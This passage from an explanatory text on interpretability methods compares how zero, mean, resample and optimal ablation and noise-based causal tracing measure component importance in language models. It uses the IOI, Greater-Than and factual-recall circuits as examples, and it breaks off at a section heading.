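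Mean ablation is neutral on average if the reference data contain equal numbers of true and false statements, but it can be far from neutral for a particular pair. If the average over the data is 8.5, the dose for the true statement above is only 0.25. For another pair with activations of 9.1 and 8.9, it is (8.5 − 9) / (9.1 − 9) = −5. The largest dose Ahmad and colleagues found under mean ablation was 5.1 in absolute value. Random resampling from a balanced set gives roughly equal chances of a dose near +1, which changes nothing, and one near −1, which swaps the signal completely.

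The dose matters because later parts of the network respond to it. Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later neurons and directions, and the contributions of 68 to the verdict changed reliably with the dose, almost linearly between −1 and +1. Most of the 68 normally counteract the signal from the main neurons. When an ablation weakens that signal, they counteract it less, which can look as if they were compensating for the ablation.

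Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in seven of the ten IOI heads that their intervention could reach. They argue that the backup behaviour Wang and colleagues reported was already present in the normal run rather than triggered by the ablation. If they are right, how much backup a study finds depends partly on the dose its ablation delivered. Their straight-line rule comes mainly from one true-or-false task, and it breaks down beyond a full swap, where many zero ablations may fall.

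### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson divide the harm from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information the model needed about the input x. Spoofing is the harm from what the replacement inserts. The replacement may make the model treat x as a different input, or it may be inconsistent with the rest of the network and produce a state that never occurred in training.

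They illustrate the first form with a classifier that uses one component to tell its two possible inputs apart. If that information were removed and the model adjusted sensibly, it would give each label a probability of 50%. The loss, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original prediction, would be log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 100%, and the loss is infinite. The component carries no information about the actual input in either case, so the whole difference in loss comes from spoofing.

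A replacement value can spoof the model without leaving the natural distribution. If it belongs to another input, it can do a great deal of harm, even though values outside the distribution can be harmless.

### The least harmful constant

A researcher who wants to know how much the model needs a component's information would like to measure deletion alone. Li and Janson's optimal ablation tries to get close by choosing the constant that does the least harm:

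a\* = the value of a that minimises the average loss between M(x; a) and M(x; A(x))

No replacement chosen without information about x can have a lower average loss than a\*, which has the lowest average loss of any constant. This includes zero and mean ablation, since each inserts a constant. It also includes any method that picks its replacement at random, independently of x, because the method's loss is an average of the losses of the values it might pick, and so can't be lower than the lowest of them. For example, if inserting 4 gives an average loss of 0.3 and inserting 6 gives 0.1, picking each half of the time gives 0.2, which is worse than always inserting 6.

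When zero ablation, mean ablation or random resampling raises the loss more than optimal ablation does, the excess must come from spoofing, because all of these methods remove the same information. This argument doesn't apply to paired resampling, which can use a different value for each x.

Li and Janson show that mean ablation is optimal if the output is linear in the component, the slope is independent of the component's value, and the loss is squared error. Language models are far from linear, and even the (a − 5)² model fails the linearity condition. Replacing a with its mean, 5, changes the output, while replacing it with a constant 4 or 6 does not.

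No formula gives a\* for a real model, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, does the same for up to 1,000 steps and stops early if the loss on separate validation data no longer improves. The guarantee applies to the true minimum, which the search may not reach.

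### How large is the difference on the IOI task?

Li and Janson ablated GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks one at a time on IOI sentences. Their loss compares the model's whole prediction before and after the ablation, so it includes changes to the probability of every word, not only the two names. The last column gives, for the median component, the loss from optimal ablation as a percentage of the loss from that row's method.

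| Replacement | Average loss | Rank correlation with paired resampling | Optimal loss as a share of this loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Random resampling | 0.0559 | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over corrupted prompts | 0.0412 | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 0.0405 | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Paired resampling | 0.0296 | 1 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, zero ablation does about nine times as much harm as optimal ablation, resample ablation does nearly six times as much, and mean ablation does three times as much. By Li and Janson's argument, spoofing accounts for at least 89% of the measured effect of zero ablation on that component and at least 67% of the effect of mean ablation.

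Paired resampling and optimal ablation nearly agree for the median component, but the average loss is more than eight times larger under paired resampling. The two methods must therefore differ greatly on some components with large effects.

The choice of ablation method changes the sizes of the heads' measured effects more than their ranking. Mean ablation and random resampling have almost the same rank correlation with paired resampling, although random resampling does considerably more harm. Zero ablation produces the most different ranking, and a researcher who used it to choose which heads to study would often choose different ones.

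The correlation of 0.907 is weaker evidence for optimal ablation than it may seem. Li and Janson treat paired resampling as the best of the earlier methods because the two prompts share most of their words, which limits contradictions. They also argue that optimal ablation may measure deletion better than paired resampling. If so, agreement between the two can't show which is more accurate. The low losses aren't evidence of accuracy either, because optimal ablation minimizes loss by design.

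### Other models and tasks

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) tested three language models and a vision transformer by ablating randomly chosen attention neurons in steps of 10% until none were left. Besides the usual methods, it tested "peak ablation", which sets a neuron to its most common value. The resampled values came from random tokens, or from random pixels for the vision transformer. The table shows the percentage of correct top predictions with half of the neurons ablated, and also with 90% ablated for RoBERTa.

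| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | Vision transformer | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 60 | 80 | 73 | 73 |
| Peak | 45 | 51 | 48 | 53 | 6 |
| Mean | 42 | 50 | 49 | 51 | 10 |
| Zero | 42 | 48 | 49 | 49 | 11 |
| Resampling | 28 | 26 | 39 | 25 | 8 |

Zero and mean ablation give similar results here because most of these neurons have values centred on zero. Resampling usually does the most damage, but its poor results partly reflect the reference data, since the resampled values came from gibberish and the means and peaks came from ordinary text and photographs. Gibberish can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral did even worse, at 18%, with values taken from text written by another language model.

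The ranking of methods also changes with the share of neurons ablated. With 90% of RoBERTa's neurons ablated, peak ablation became more harmful than mean and zero ablation. Resampling from random tokens became the least harmful method as measured by cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes.

Some results barely depend on the method. *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small on factual recall, and the first MLP block ranked first whether the study swapped, zeroed or averaged activations, though the effect sizes differed. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) removed the components it had identified as necessary for a prediction, and the results under zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven percentage points. The three methods agreed far less when the study kept only those components and replaced everything else.

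### What optimal ablation does not fix

Optimal ablation reduces spoofing but doesn't eliminate it. Li and Janson give the case of a component that always carries strong, exact information about the input, so that no value is neutral. In the model with two copies of s, the least harmful constant is 0, which changes the output from 0 to 1. The normal output is 0 on every input, so producing it requires no information about s, and all the remaining harm comes from the contradiction between the two copies.

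The search also doesn't favor natural values. Li and Janson restrict each head's constant to values that the head could write to the residual stream, but the least harmful of these may be one the head never produces.

A third problem is that an optimised constant may activate mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson think a model is unlikely to have many such dormant mechanisms, because they would waste capacity. The backup heads in the IOI circuit count against that argument, unless Ahmad and colleagues are right that these heads are active even without ablation.

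Optimal ablation also depends on reference data. The best constant for IOI sentences may be a poor one for Greater-Than, and changing the loss could change the best constant. Li and Janson concede that "importance" has no precise definition and that there may be no mathematical way to prove one measure of it correct.

Training with dropout could in principle make zero a neutral value. Dropout zeroes random parts of a network during training so that the network learns to cope without them. Li and Janson argue that in a network trained this way, zero signals that a component has stopped working, so zero ablation measures deletion accurately. But retraining with dropout produces a different model from the one being studied, and dropout encourages a network to spread the same computation over many components, which makes each of them look less important.

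### The case for resampling

*Causal scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) tests an explanation of a neural network by replacing the activations that the explanation treats as irrelevant with activations from other inputs, then checking whether the model behaves as before. The paper gives three reasons for preferring random resampling to zero and mean ablation.

Their first objection is that zero and mean ablation take the model off its natural distribution in an unprincipled way. Li and Janson reply that almost any intervention inside a network does this. The other neurons in a layer nearly determine the value of any one neuron, so replacing that value creates a combination that essentially never occurs naturally. Resampling has the same problem, which is why it did the most harm in the model with two copies of s.

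The second objection is that zero and mean ablation can raise or lower performance arbitrarily. Suppose a model predicts house prices, and one module is irrelevant to the houses under study. The module never takes its average value in ordinary use, so training hasn't constrained how the model behaves at that value, and by chance the model predicts higher prices there. Mean ablation then worsens predictions for houses the model already overprices, which makes the module look useful, and improves predictions for houses it underprices, which makes the module look harmful. Resampling avoids both errors by using values that the module does take.

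But resampling has its own bias, because each draw pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. For example, a name mover head copies a name, so replacing its activation with one from a sentence about Alice promotes "Alice" instead of leaving the model's prediction spread across several names.

Resample ablation can raise a model's loss above that of a model with no information. For example, a model that chooses between two equally common labels, is always right, and gives its choice a probability of 99% has a loss of 0.01. If all of its information passes through one component, randomly resampling that component makes the model wrong half of the time but just as confident, so its average loss rises to about 2.3. A model with no information that gave each label 50% would have a loss of only 0.69. Using more draws makes the estimate of 2.3 more precise but doesn't bring it closer to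 0.69.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge a version of this. Their baseline for a worthless explanation shuffles the model's outputs among the inputs, which gives a higher loss than a well-calibrated guess would. They chose this baseline because they want to explain the model's guesses, including its confident ones.

Their third objection is that zero and mean ablation remove variation that the model may depend on. They imagine a network trained with dropout that normally uses modules M1 and M2. If M2 drops out, a third module, M3, takes over and does almost as well. If M2's mean output is zero, zero and mean ablation both activate M3, so performance barely falls and M2 seems irrelevant. Resampling M2 instead gives the network a plausible but wrong value, so M3 stays inactive and performance drops.

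Li and Janson would count that drop as spoofing, correctly for their purpose, since the network can perform the task without M2. For a researcher who wants to know whether M2 takes part in ordinary predictions, the drop is the correct result, because a wrong value can do harm only if other layers use it. Optimal ablation would also miss M2, because it never does more harm than zero ablation, which does almost none here.

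## What does adding noise show that swapping a word does not?

In causal tracing, a researcher damages the input with random noise or a different word, then restores one activation at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. Strong noise removes most of the information in a subject's name, while a swapped word removes only what distinguishes that name from its replacement. Noise can therefore reveal components that a swap misses, but it also gives the model an input that no text could produce.

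### Causal tracing step by step

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer relative of GPT-2 small, recalls facts. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the method needs three runs:

1. In the clean run, save every activation and record the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, add random numbers to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" and record the new, lower probability.
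3. In the restored run, keep the noisy embeddings but put back one saved activation, at one layer and one position.

effect of the activation = probability of "Seattle" in the restored run − probability in the corrupted run

Meng and colleagues repeated this for every layer and position on 1,000 facts, with ten draws of noise for each. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, regained 8.7 percentage points.

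Restoring a single MLP or attention output did almost nothing, so "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs regained up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs regained up to 1.6. The paper concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. The paper's editing method, ROME, builds on this conclusion by changing the weights of one MLP layer so that, for example, the model places the Space Needle in Paris.

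Swapping a word differs from adding noise only in the kind of corruption. The researcher changes "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in".

### Why the noise has to be strong

Meng and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise to three times that of the embeddings. A rough calculation shows what this does. Suppose the numbers in an embedding are centred on zero with standard deviation σ, and the noise has standard deviation *k*σ. Then:

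share of the variance that comes from the original = 1 / (1 + *k*²)

similarity in direction to the original ≈ 1 / √(1 + *k*²)

With *k* = 1, half of the variance is original and the similarity is about 0.71, where 1 means the same direction. With *k* = 3, 10% of the variance is original and the similarity is 0.32. Unrelated directions in a space of more than a thousand dimensions have a similarity close to zero, so even the stronger noise preserves some information about the name.

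At the weaker noise setting, the model can often still identify the subject. Meng and colleagues found that the corrupted run then did nearly as well as the clean one, which left almost nothing to restore. If noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" only from 27% to 26%, a component that fully repairs the damage raises it by one percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from chance. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, noise only slightly weaker than the original setting can let the model recover the answer.

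Rescaling the score doesn't solve the problem, because it divides by the same tiny gap. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which traces how language models use an analyst's claims when they estimate a number, caps the top and bottom 5% of its recovery scores for this reason. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, discard facts whose recall the noise doesn't disrupt enough. This makes the scores more stable, but the results then apply only to facts whose recall noise can disrupt.

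Meng and colleagues also tried uniform noise and noise with the same average and spread as real embeddings. Both produced smaller effects that were still large enough to trace. These checks show that the result doesn't depend on one kind of noise, but they don't test whether it holds when the input is changed without adding noise.

### The same facts under a word swap

Zhang and Nanda tested this on 145 pairs of factual prompts. The two prompts in each pair had the same number of tokens but different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". GPT-2 XL gave the correct answers an average probability of 49%. Zhang and Nanda corrupted each prompt by adding noise or by replacing it with the other prompt in its pair, then restored the original activations of five neighbouring MLP layers at the last subject token.

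Adding noise produced a clear peak in the effect around layer 16, as in the original study, but the peak was hardly visible when a word was swapped instead. The peak was two to five times higher with noise across different numbers of restored layers, for both probability and logit difference.

Restoring several layers together also helped create the peak. Under noise, restoring three, five or ten layers at once gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 or 1.59 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring them one by one. Restoring single layers gave only a weak peak. The layers may have a joint effect that none has alone, or restoring a block may keep corrupted information from re-entering between its layers.

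The swaps gave more support to the other half of the original claim, that the end of the subject's name matters most. Zhang and Nanda summed the MLP effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio, by probability | Ratio, by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Word swap | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

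The last subject token stands out more under swaps than under noise on both measures. Under noise, it even ranks below the middle tokens on logit difference. The swap results therefore support the importance of the last subject token but weaken the case that particular layers are important.

### Different heads on the IOI task

Zhang and Nanda made the same comparison on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. In the sentence about John and Mary, for example, they either added noise to the second "John" or replaced it with "Mary". They then restored each attention head's output in turn over 500 sentences and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average.

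| Corruption and score | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Swap, logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise, logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Swap, probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Noise, probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Each head is labeled with its layer number and then its head number, both counted from zero. The results from noise and swaps differ on only one head when scored by logit difference (3.0, which detects duplicate names) and on five when scored by probability. Every head in the table belongs to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found, so the two corruptions mostly picked out different parts of the same circuit.

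In one case, when measuring probability, Zhang and Nanda detected a harmful head with noise but not with a swap. The head, 11.10, lowers the score of the correct name. After the swap, "Mary" had a probability of only 3%, so restoring the head could lower it by at most three points, barely enough to count as a detection. After noise, "Mary" still had 13%, so a larger drop was possible. Measuring logit difference instead removed this problem for swaps.

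Noise fails more clearly for head 0.10. On clean text, this head helps by attending from the second "John" to the first and signalling the repetition. But under noise, restoring its clean output appeared to reduce the model's performance. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embedding directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared.

Noise and the swap also had different effects on the name mover heads, which copy the answer. On clean sentences, these heads gave "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. The swap preserved this pattern with the two names exchanged. With noise, the heads gave 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John". Zhang and Nanda take this as a sign that noise disrupts the mechanism. But an intact head that lacked information about which name was repeated might also split its attention about evenly, so the split alone is weak evidence of a malfunction.

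In a more informative test, Zhang and Nanda tried to repair the damage by restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers. After a word swap, this brought the logit difference back to 1.04, where 1 is the clean level. Under noise it reached only 0.49, so some other effect of the noise was still interfering. They call their evidence tentative.

Which word a researcher corrupts can matter more than how they corrupt it. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", each method missed at least two of the three name movers. Both methods found all three by logit difference when "Mary" and the first "John" were corrupted instead.

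### Does noise always exaggerate?

The pattern reversed on arithmetic. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, two worked arithmetic problems and a third to complete. They either added noise to the numbers in the third problem or replaced them with other numbers, then restored one MLP layer at a time at the end of the prompt. For addition and subtraction, swapping numbers concentrated the effect more sharply than adding noise, by up to a factor of four. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

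Zhang and Nanda do not call the noise results on factual recall illusory or inflated. Swapping a word is also a choice of perturbation, and the lower peak it produces isn't necessarily more accurate. They recommend swapping words where possible, because both prompts are then ordinary text, and adding noise when there is no suitable second prompt.

Their case against noise looks strongest on the Greater-Than task, where the swap replaced the last two digits of the starting year with 01. Scored by logit difference, the swap detected five heads. Noise found three of these, missed the other two, and added five new ones, and its plots showed little localisation. Earlier researchers had also identified the two missed heads, but they used the same 01 replacement, so their agreement with the swap is not independent confirmation. On a task about completing the documentation of Python functions, both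 corruptions gave the same two most important heads under all three scores, although noise also produced a lot of clutter.

### What a swap cannot detect

Swapping a word can reveal only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. If a component has the same activation on both, copying that activation from one run to the other changes nothing, however much the model depends on the component.

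Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but misses those that respond to any political leader and those that make the model answer with a country.

A small model makes the blind spot exact. Suppose one component recognises a politician's name and adds 3 to the logit of every country. A second identifies the politician and adds 3 to the logit of that person's country. On the Merkel prompt, Germany scores 6 and America 3. On the Biden prompt the scores are reversed. Suppose also that noise on the name silences both components, so that both countries score 0. Restoring each component from the Merkel run then has these effects:

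| Component restored | Germany's logit, after swap | Germany's logit, after noise | Logit difference, after swap | Logit difference, after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises a politician | 0 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Identifies the politician | +3 | +3 | +6 | +3 |

Swapping the word can't reveal the first component under any score. Adding noise can, but only if the researcher measures Germany's own logit or probability. The component raises the logits of Germany and America equally, so its effect cancels in the difference between them. A researcher using noise to study shared processing therefore needs to avoid the logit difference, even though it is usually the best score for swaps.

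Adding noise can also miss relevant components. Causal tracing usually adds noise only to the subject's name and leaves "is the leader of" intact. A component that uses those words to choose a country gets nearly the same input in the clean and noised runs, so restoring its clean activation may have little effect.

The peak at layer 16 may also be higher under noise because noise removes the information that the subject is a landmark, while swapping the Eiffel Tower for Kinkakuji Temple leaves it in place. Some of the peak may come from MLP blocks that recognise a landmark. They can't account for all of it by raising every city's logit equally, because that wouldn't change the logit difference, and Zhang and Nanda also found a higher peak under noise with that metric. But a model might need to recognise a landmark before it can retrieve the right city, in which case restoring the general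 information would help with the specific answer too. The experiments don't separate this explanation from the possibility that noise breaks the model.

A researcher can find some of what a single swap misses by making several different swaps. For example, replacing "in the city of" with "in the country of" while keeping the landmark fixed traces how the model selects which fact to recall. Each new pair of prompts still needs matching tokens, and comparing the two prompts doesn't reveal the effect of anything they share.

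### Where does factual recall happen?

Li and Janson replaced the noise with optimal ablation, overwriting the subject's embeddings in GPT-2 XL with a learned constant. The constant was the same for every subject, so it carried no information about the particular one. On held-out facts, it lowered the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 8.7%, compared with 12.3% under noise, so it removed more of what the model needed.

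It also located the effect more precisely. Restoring attention layers 30–34 at the end of the prompt recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20.2% under noise. For groups of layers centred on layers 15–23, recovery averaged only 1.7%, compared with 7.0% under noise. Attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered over 8% on their own, so Li and Janson could identify individual layers, whereas with noise they had needed to restore large groups together.

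The higher peak is partly a product of the method, since the constant was trained to make the run with the restored component match the original as closely as possible. The low figures for layers 15–23 are better evidence, because the same training should have raised them too. Noise may therefore make layers that contribute little appear to have small effects. These results concern attention late in the prompt, so they don't settle the dispute over the MLP peak at layer 16.

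In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) kept the noise but varied the model, tracing facts in 17 models. Restoring early MLP layers had the familiar large effect in most GPT and LLaMA models, but in Qwen models and DeepSeek models derived from them, restoring early attention layers also had a large effect. But in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, holding the most important attention layers at their corrupted values reduced the effect of restoring the hidden state by only 8%, while doing the same to the MLP layers reduced it by 84%.

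Choe and colleagues argue that information can flow around a blocked attention layer. They then zeroed the attention outputs of five consecutive layers, which substantially reduced the number of relevant words among Qwen's predictions. They conclude that Qwen models recall facts more through attention than through MLPs. But the 84% drop suggests that the MLPs remain essential. Early attention could gather the parts of a name before an MLP looks up the fact.

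Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that the early-to-middle MLP site mattered most in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and that attention played a secondary role. Both studies used noise at three standard deviations, so noise strength doesn't explain their different emphasis. Park and Jo found the same site in LLaMA-3 and in two diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. A gradient-based method and tests that switched off MLPs both supported the location, so the finding doesn't depend on noise alone.

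The evidence for a single layer is much weaker. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris through three wordings. The strongest layer was 16 for "is in the middle of", 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". This is only one fact, but an editing method that changes one layer would have to choose one of the three. The traced layer also doesn't reliably show where an edit will work. Park and Jo found that their best layers for editing overlapped with the traced site but didn't match it, and they chose the layers by testing edits directly.

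### Noise in 2025 and 2026

Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that researchers had not used noise much recently, but it has been common since, often at the original strength. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Chameleons*, used it to study how an irrelevant sentence about Honda can lead a model to name Japanese as the original language of a film. *Trust, but Don't Verify* applies it to whole passages of an analyst's presentation, where a counterfactual passage with matching tokens would be hard to write. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) extends causal tracing to a model that handles text and speech.

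Lu and colleagues used noise on models that divide each MLP block into many "experts" and send each token to only a few. They restored a whole block's output at the end of the prompt, then restored the contributions of its experts. In Qwen3, one expert accounted for about half of the block's effect. In Mixtral, the expert they selected did worse than the other active expert, and the recovery depended on the pair. The main pattern in Qwen3 held when they varied the noise strength, but they used only one random draw per fact and did not repeat the test with word swaps.

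## Does the ablation method decide which circuit is found?

One way to test the IOI circuit is to keep its 26 attention heads and ablate the other 118 by replacing their outputs. The choice of replacement value can change a single head's score severalfold, and this test applies that choice to most of the model's heads at once.

Changing the ablation method can change the score of a circuit already found. It can also lead a search to a different circuit, which is more serious because researchers infer the model's algorithm from the circuit.

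### Nodes and edges

Every component in a transformer reads a sum of earlier outputs, so researchers can draw the model as a graph. Each head or MLP block is a node, and an edge connects it to each later component that reads its output. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. Ablating a node replaces its output for all later components, while ablating an edge replaces that output for only one of them.

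Suppose a researcher claims that information passes from head A to head B and from B to head C. Ablating all the other nodes leaves the direct edge from A to C intact, even though the claim doesn't include it. Ablating all the other edges ablates that edge too, so edge ablation matches the claim more closely.

### How ACDC prunes a model

Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output:

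1. Take one edge into the current node and replace the value it carries with the value from a corrupted prompt.
2. Measure how far the model's prediction is now from the original, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.
3. If the divergence has grown by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Test the node's remaining incoming edges, then move to an earlier node and repeat until no nodes are left.

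The rule for removing an edge is

divergence without the edge − divergence with the edge < τ

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. One run on IOI kept nine heads, all from the circuit Wang and colleagues had found. A run with a much lower threshold kept 443 edges. This larger circuit included heads that lower the correct name's score, which the smaller one had missed, but also many heads that the manual study did not document.

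ACDC keeps removed edges ablated for the rest of the search, so the replacement value affects both the edge being tested and the state of the model during the test.

### Six choices in one test

Miller and colleagues list six choices that define a circuit test. The last two columns of the table below show how two of the seven studies they reviewed made these choices.

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues, testing the IOI circuit | Conmy and colleagues, ACDC |
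|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads, MLP blocks, neurons or smaller features | Heads | Heads and MLP blocks |
| Type of part | Nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output | Nodes | Edges |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, noise or a value from another input | Mean | Value from another input |
| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit specifies | Specific | All |
| Direction | Damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one | Damage | Damage |
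| Set | The circuit or everything outside it | Everything outside | Everything outside |

These two studies differ on four of the six choices. No two of the seven studies match on all six choices, but the ACDC and Greater-Than studies differ only in whether they intervened on edges or on whole paths.

Combining the two directions with the two sets gives four possible tests. Damaging the circuit in a clean run should destroy the behaviour, while damaging everything else should preserve it. Repairing the circuit in a corrupted run should restore the behaviour, while repairing everything else should not.

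A researcher can test whether a circuit is sufficient by restoring its clean outputs in a corrupted run or by ablating all edges outside it in a clean run. The two tests are not equivalent because, in the first, clean information can also reach the output through edges outside the circuit. Ablating those edges prevents this.

### The IOI circuit under other tests

Wang and colleagues scored their circuit by the share of the logit difference that it recovered:

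score = 100 × (logit difference with everything else ablated) / (logit difference of the full model)

Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and varied the test. The original test gave a score of 87%. A score above 100% means the isolated circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, and a negative score means it favours the wrong name.

| Change | Effect on the score |
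|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher, with a median well above 100% |
| Resample instead of averaging | Lower |
| Ignore token positions | Lower |
| Average over more reference sentences | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%. The score above 100% is particularly awkward because it comes from ablating edges at specific token positions, the test that best matches the circuit Wang and colleagues described.

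Edge tests don't always give higher scores. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a study of how circuits vary with the input, zeroing whole outputs left the larger models with 35–90% accuracy, while zeroing edges left them with at most 0.5%. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* points out that when researchers switch from nodes to edges, a circuit can appear to lose all the parts they could remove without hurting performance, although a finer division should only reveal more of them.

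The effect of the reference set is easier to explain. Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven three-name sentences per template. Averaging over one sentence is the same as resampling, and an average over a few sentences still carries traces of their particular names. Those traces probably push the model towards wrong answers, and they fade as the set grows. This would also explain why resampling gives lower scores than averaging.

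The order of averaging is purely a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1:

ratio of the averages = (3 + 1) / (4 + 0.5) = 89%

average of the ratios = (75% + 200%) / 2 = 138%

Wang and colleagues used the ratio of the averages. This is more stable than the average of the ratios, which gives great weight to prompts on which the full model scores the two names almost equally, since even a small change there is a large percentage. However, the ratio of the averages doesn't show how much the circuit's performance varies between prompts.

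Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely between individual prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit that greatly overshoots on some prompts and fails on others can still match the full model on average.

Scores were also higher when the repeated name came first ("John and Mary … John") than when it came second ("Mary and John … John"). *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the same gap for an automatically discovered circuit. That circuit scored 0.20 on the first kind of prompt and −0.12 on the second, even though the search had used only the second.

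Miller and colleagues argue that a different test might have led Wang and colleagues to a different circuit. This is plausible, but re-testing a fixed circuit can't establish it.

### Documentation and sports

Miller and colleagues repeated the exercise on a circuit that completes Python function documentation, found in a small model with four attention layers and no MLP blocks. When they ablated edges, the circuit gave far more correct answers with mean ablation than with resampling. Restricting the circuit to its stated token positions lowered its scores, whereas the same restriction raised them on IOI.

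Mean ablation can also be the harder test. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that circuits for the same kind of task worked when the rest of the model carried activations from corrupted prompts. Under mean ablation, their accuracy was 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B.

The largest reversal in Miller and colleagues' study was on a task about athletes. The language model Pythia 2.8B reads a prompt such as "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf. Fact: Phil Simms plays the sport of". The score is the share of prompts on which the correct sport has the highest logit among football, baseball and basketball. When activations were resampled from a prompt about another athlete, the circuit's score fell to 0%.

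Guessing would give 33% accuracy, and mean-ablating the whole model gives about the same. Resampling the whole model gives 0%, because the replacement activations always come from an athlete who plays a different sport. Under resampling, the circuit therefore had to outweigh evidence for a wrong answer.

Suppose the circuit adds 2 to the logit of the athlete's sport and the rest of the model adds 3. Mean ablation removes the 3, so the correct sport's logit is highest by 2. Resampling moves the 3 to another sport, whose logit is then higher by 1. If every prompt works this way, the circuit scores 100% under mean ablation and 0% under resampling, although its own contribution is the same in both.

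The original study looked for where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have found a complete circuit, so the zero doesn't refute it. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance with both replacement values, which supports the study's narrower claim.

### A model with a known answer

No one knows the true circuit of a trained language model, so Conmy and colleagues also used tiny transformers built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a program directly into a transformer's weights. Because they knew the program, they could check whether a search had found the right edges.

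One program, X-Proportion, outputs the share of letters that are "x" up to and including each position:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | y | x | z | x | w |
| Output | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/4 | 2/5 |

An MLP block marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0. An attention head then averages the marks up to the current position. To do so, it needs to know which positions come earlier, and it gets this information directly from the input. Four connections matter:

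| Connection | What the model uses it for | Needed under resampling? | Needed under zero ablation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to MLP block | Letters | Yes | Yes |
| MLP block to head | Marks for "x" | Yes | Yes |
| Input to head | Positions | No | Yes |
| Head to output | The proportions | Yes | Yes |

If a researcher resamples the connection from the input to the head, using the sequence z, w, w, y, x, the letters change but the positions stay the same. The head doesn't use the letters on this connection, so the output doesn't change and a search would remove the edge. If the researcher resamples the input to the MLP block instead, the marks change and the output becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 1/5.

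Zeroing the edge from the input to the head removes the position information, so the head can no longer distinguish earlier letters from later ones. If it then gave all five letters equal weight, it would output 2/5 everywhere. Zero ablation therefore keeps the edge in the circuit.

Miller and colleagues conclude that both circuits are correct. The circuit needs the extra edge if the task includes working out positions, but not if the task is only to respond to different letters in known positions.

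### When the search and the answer key use different ablations

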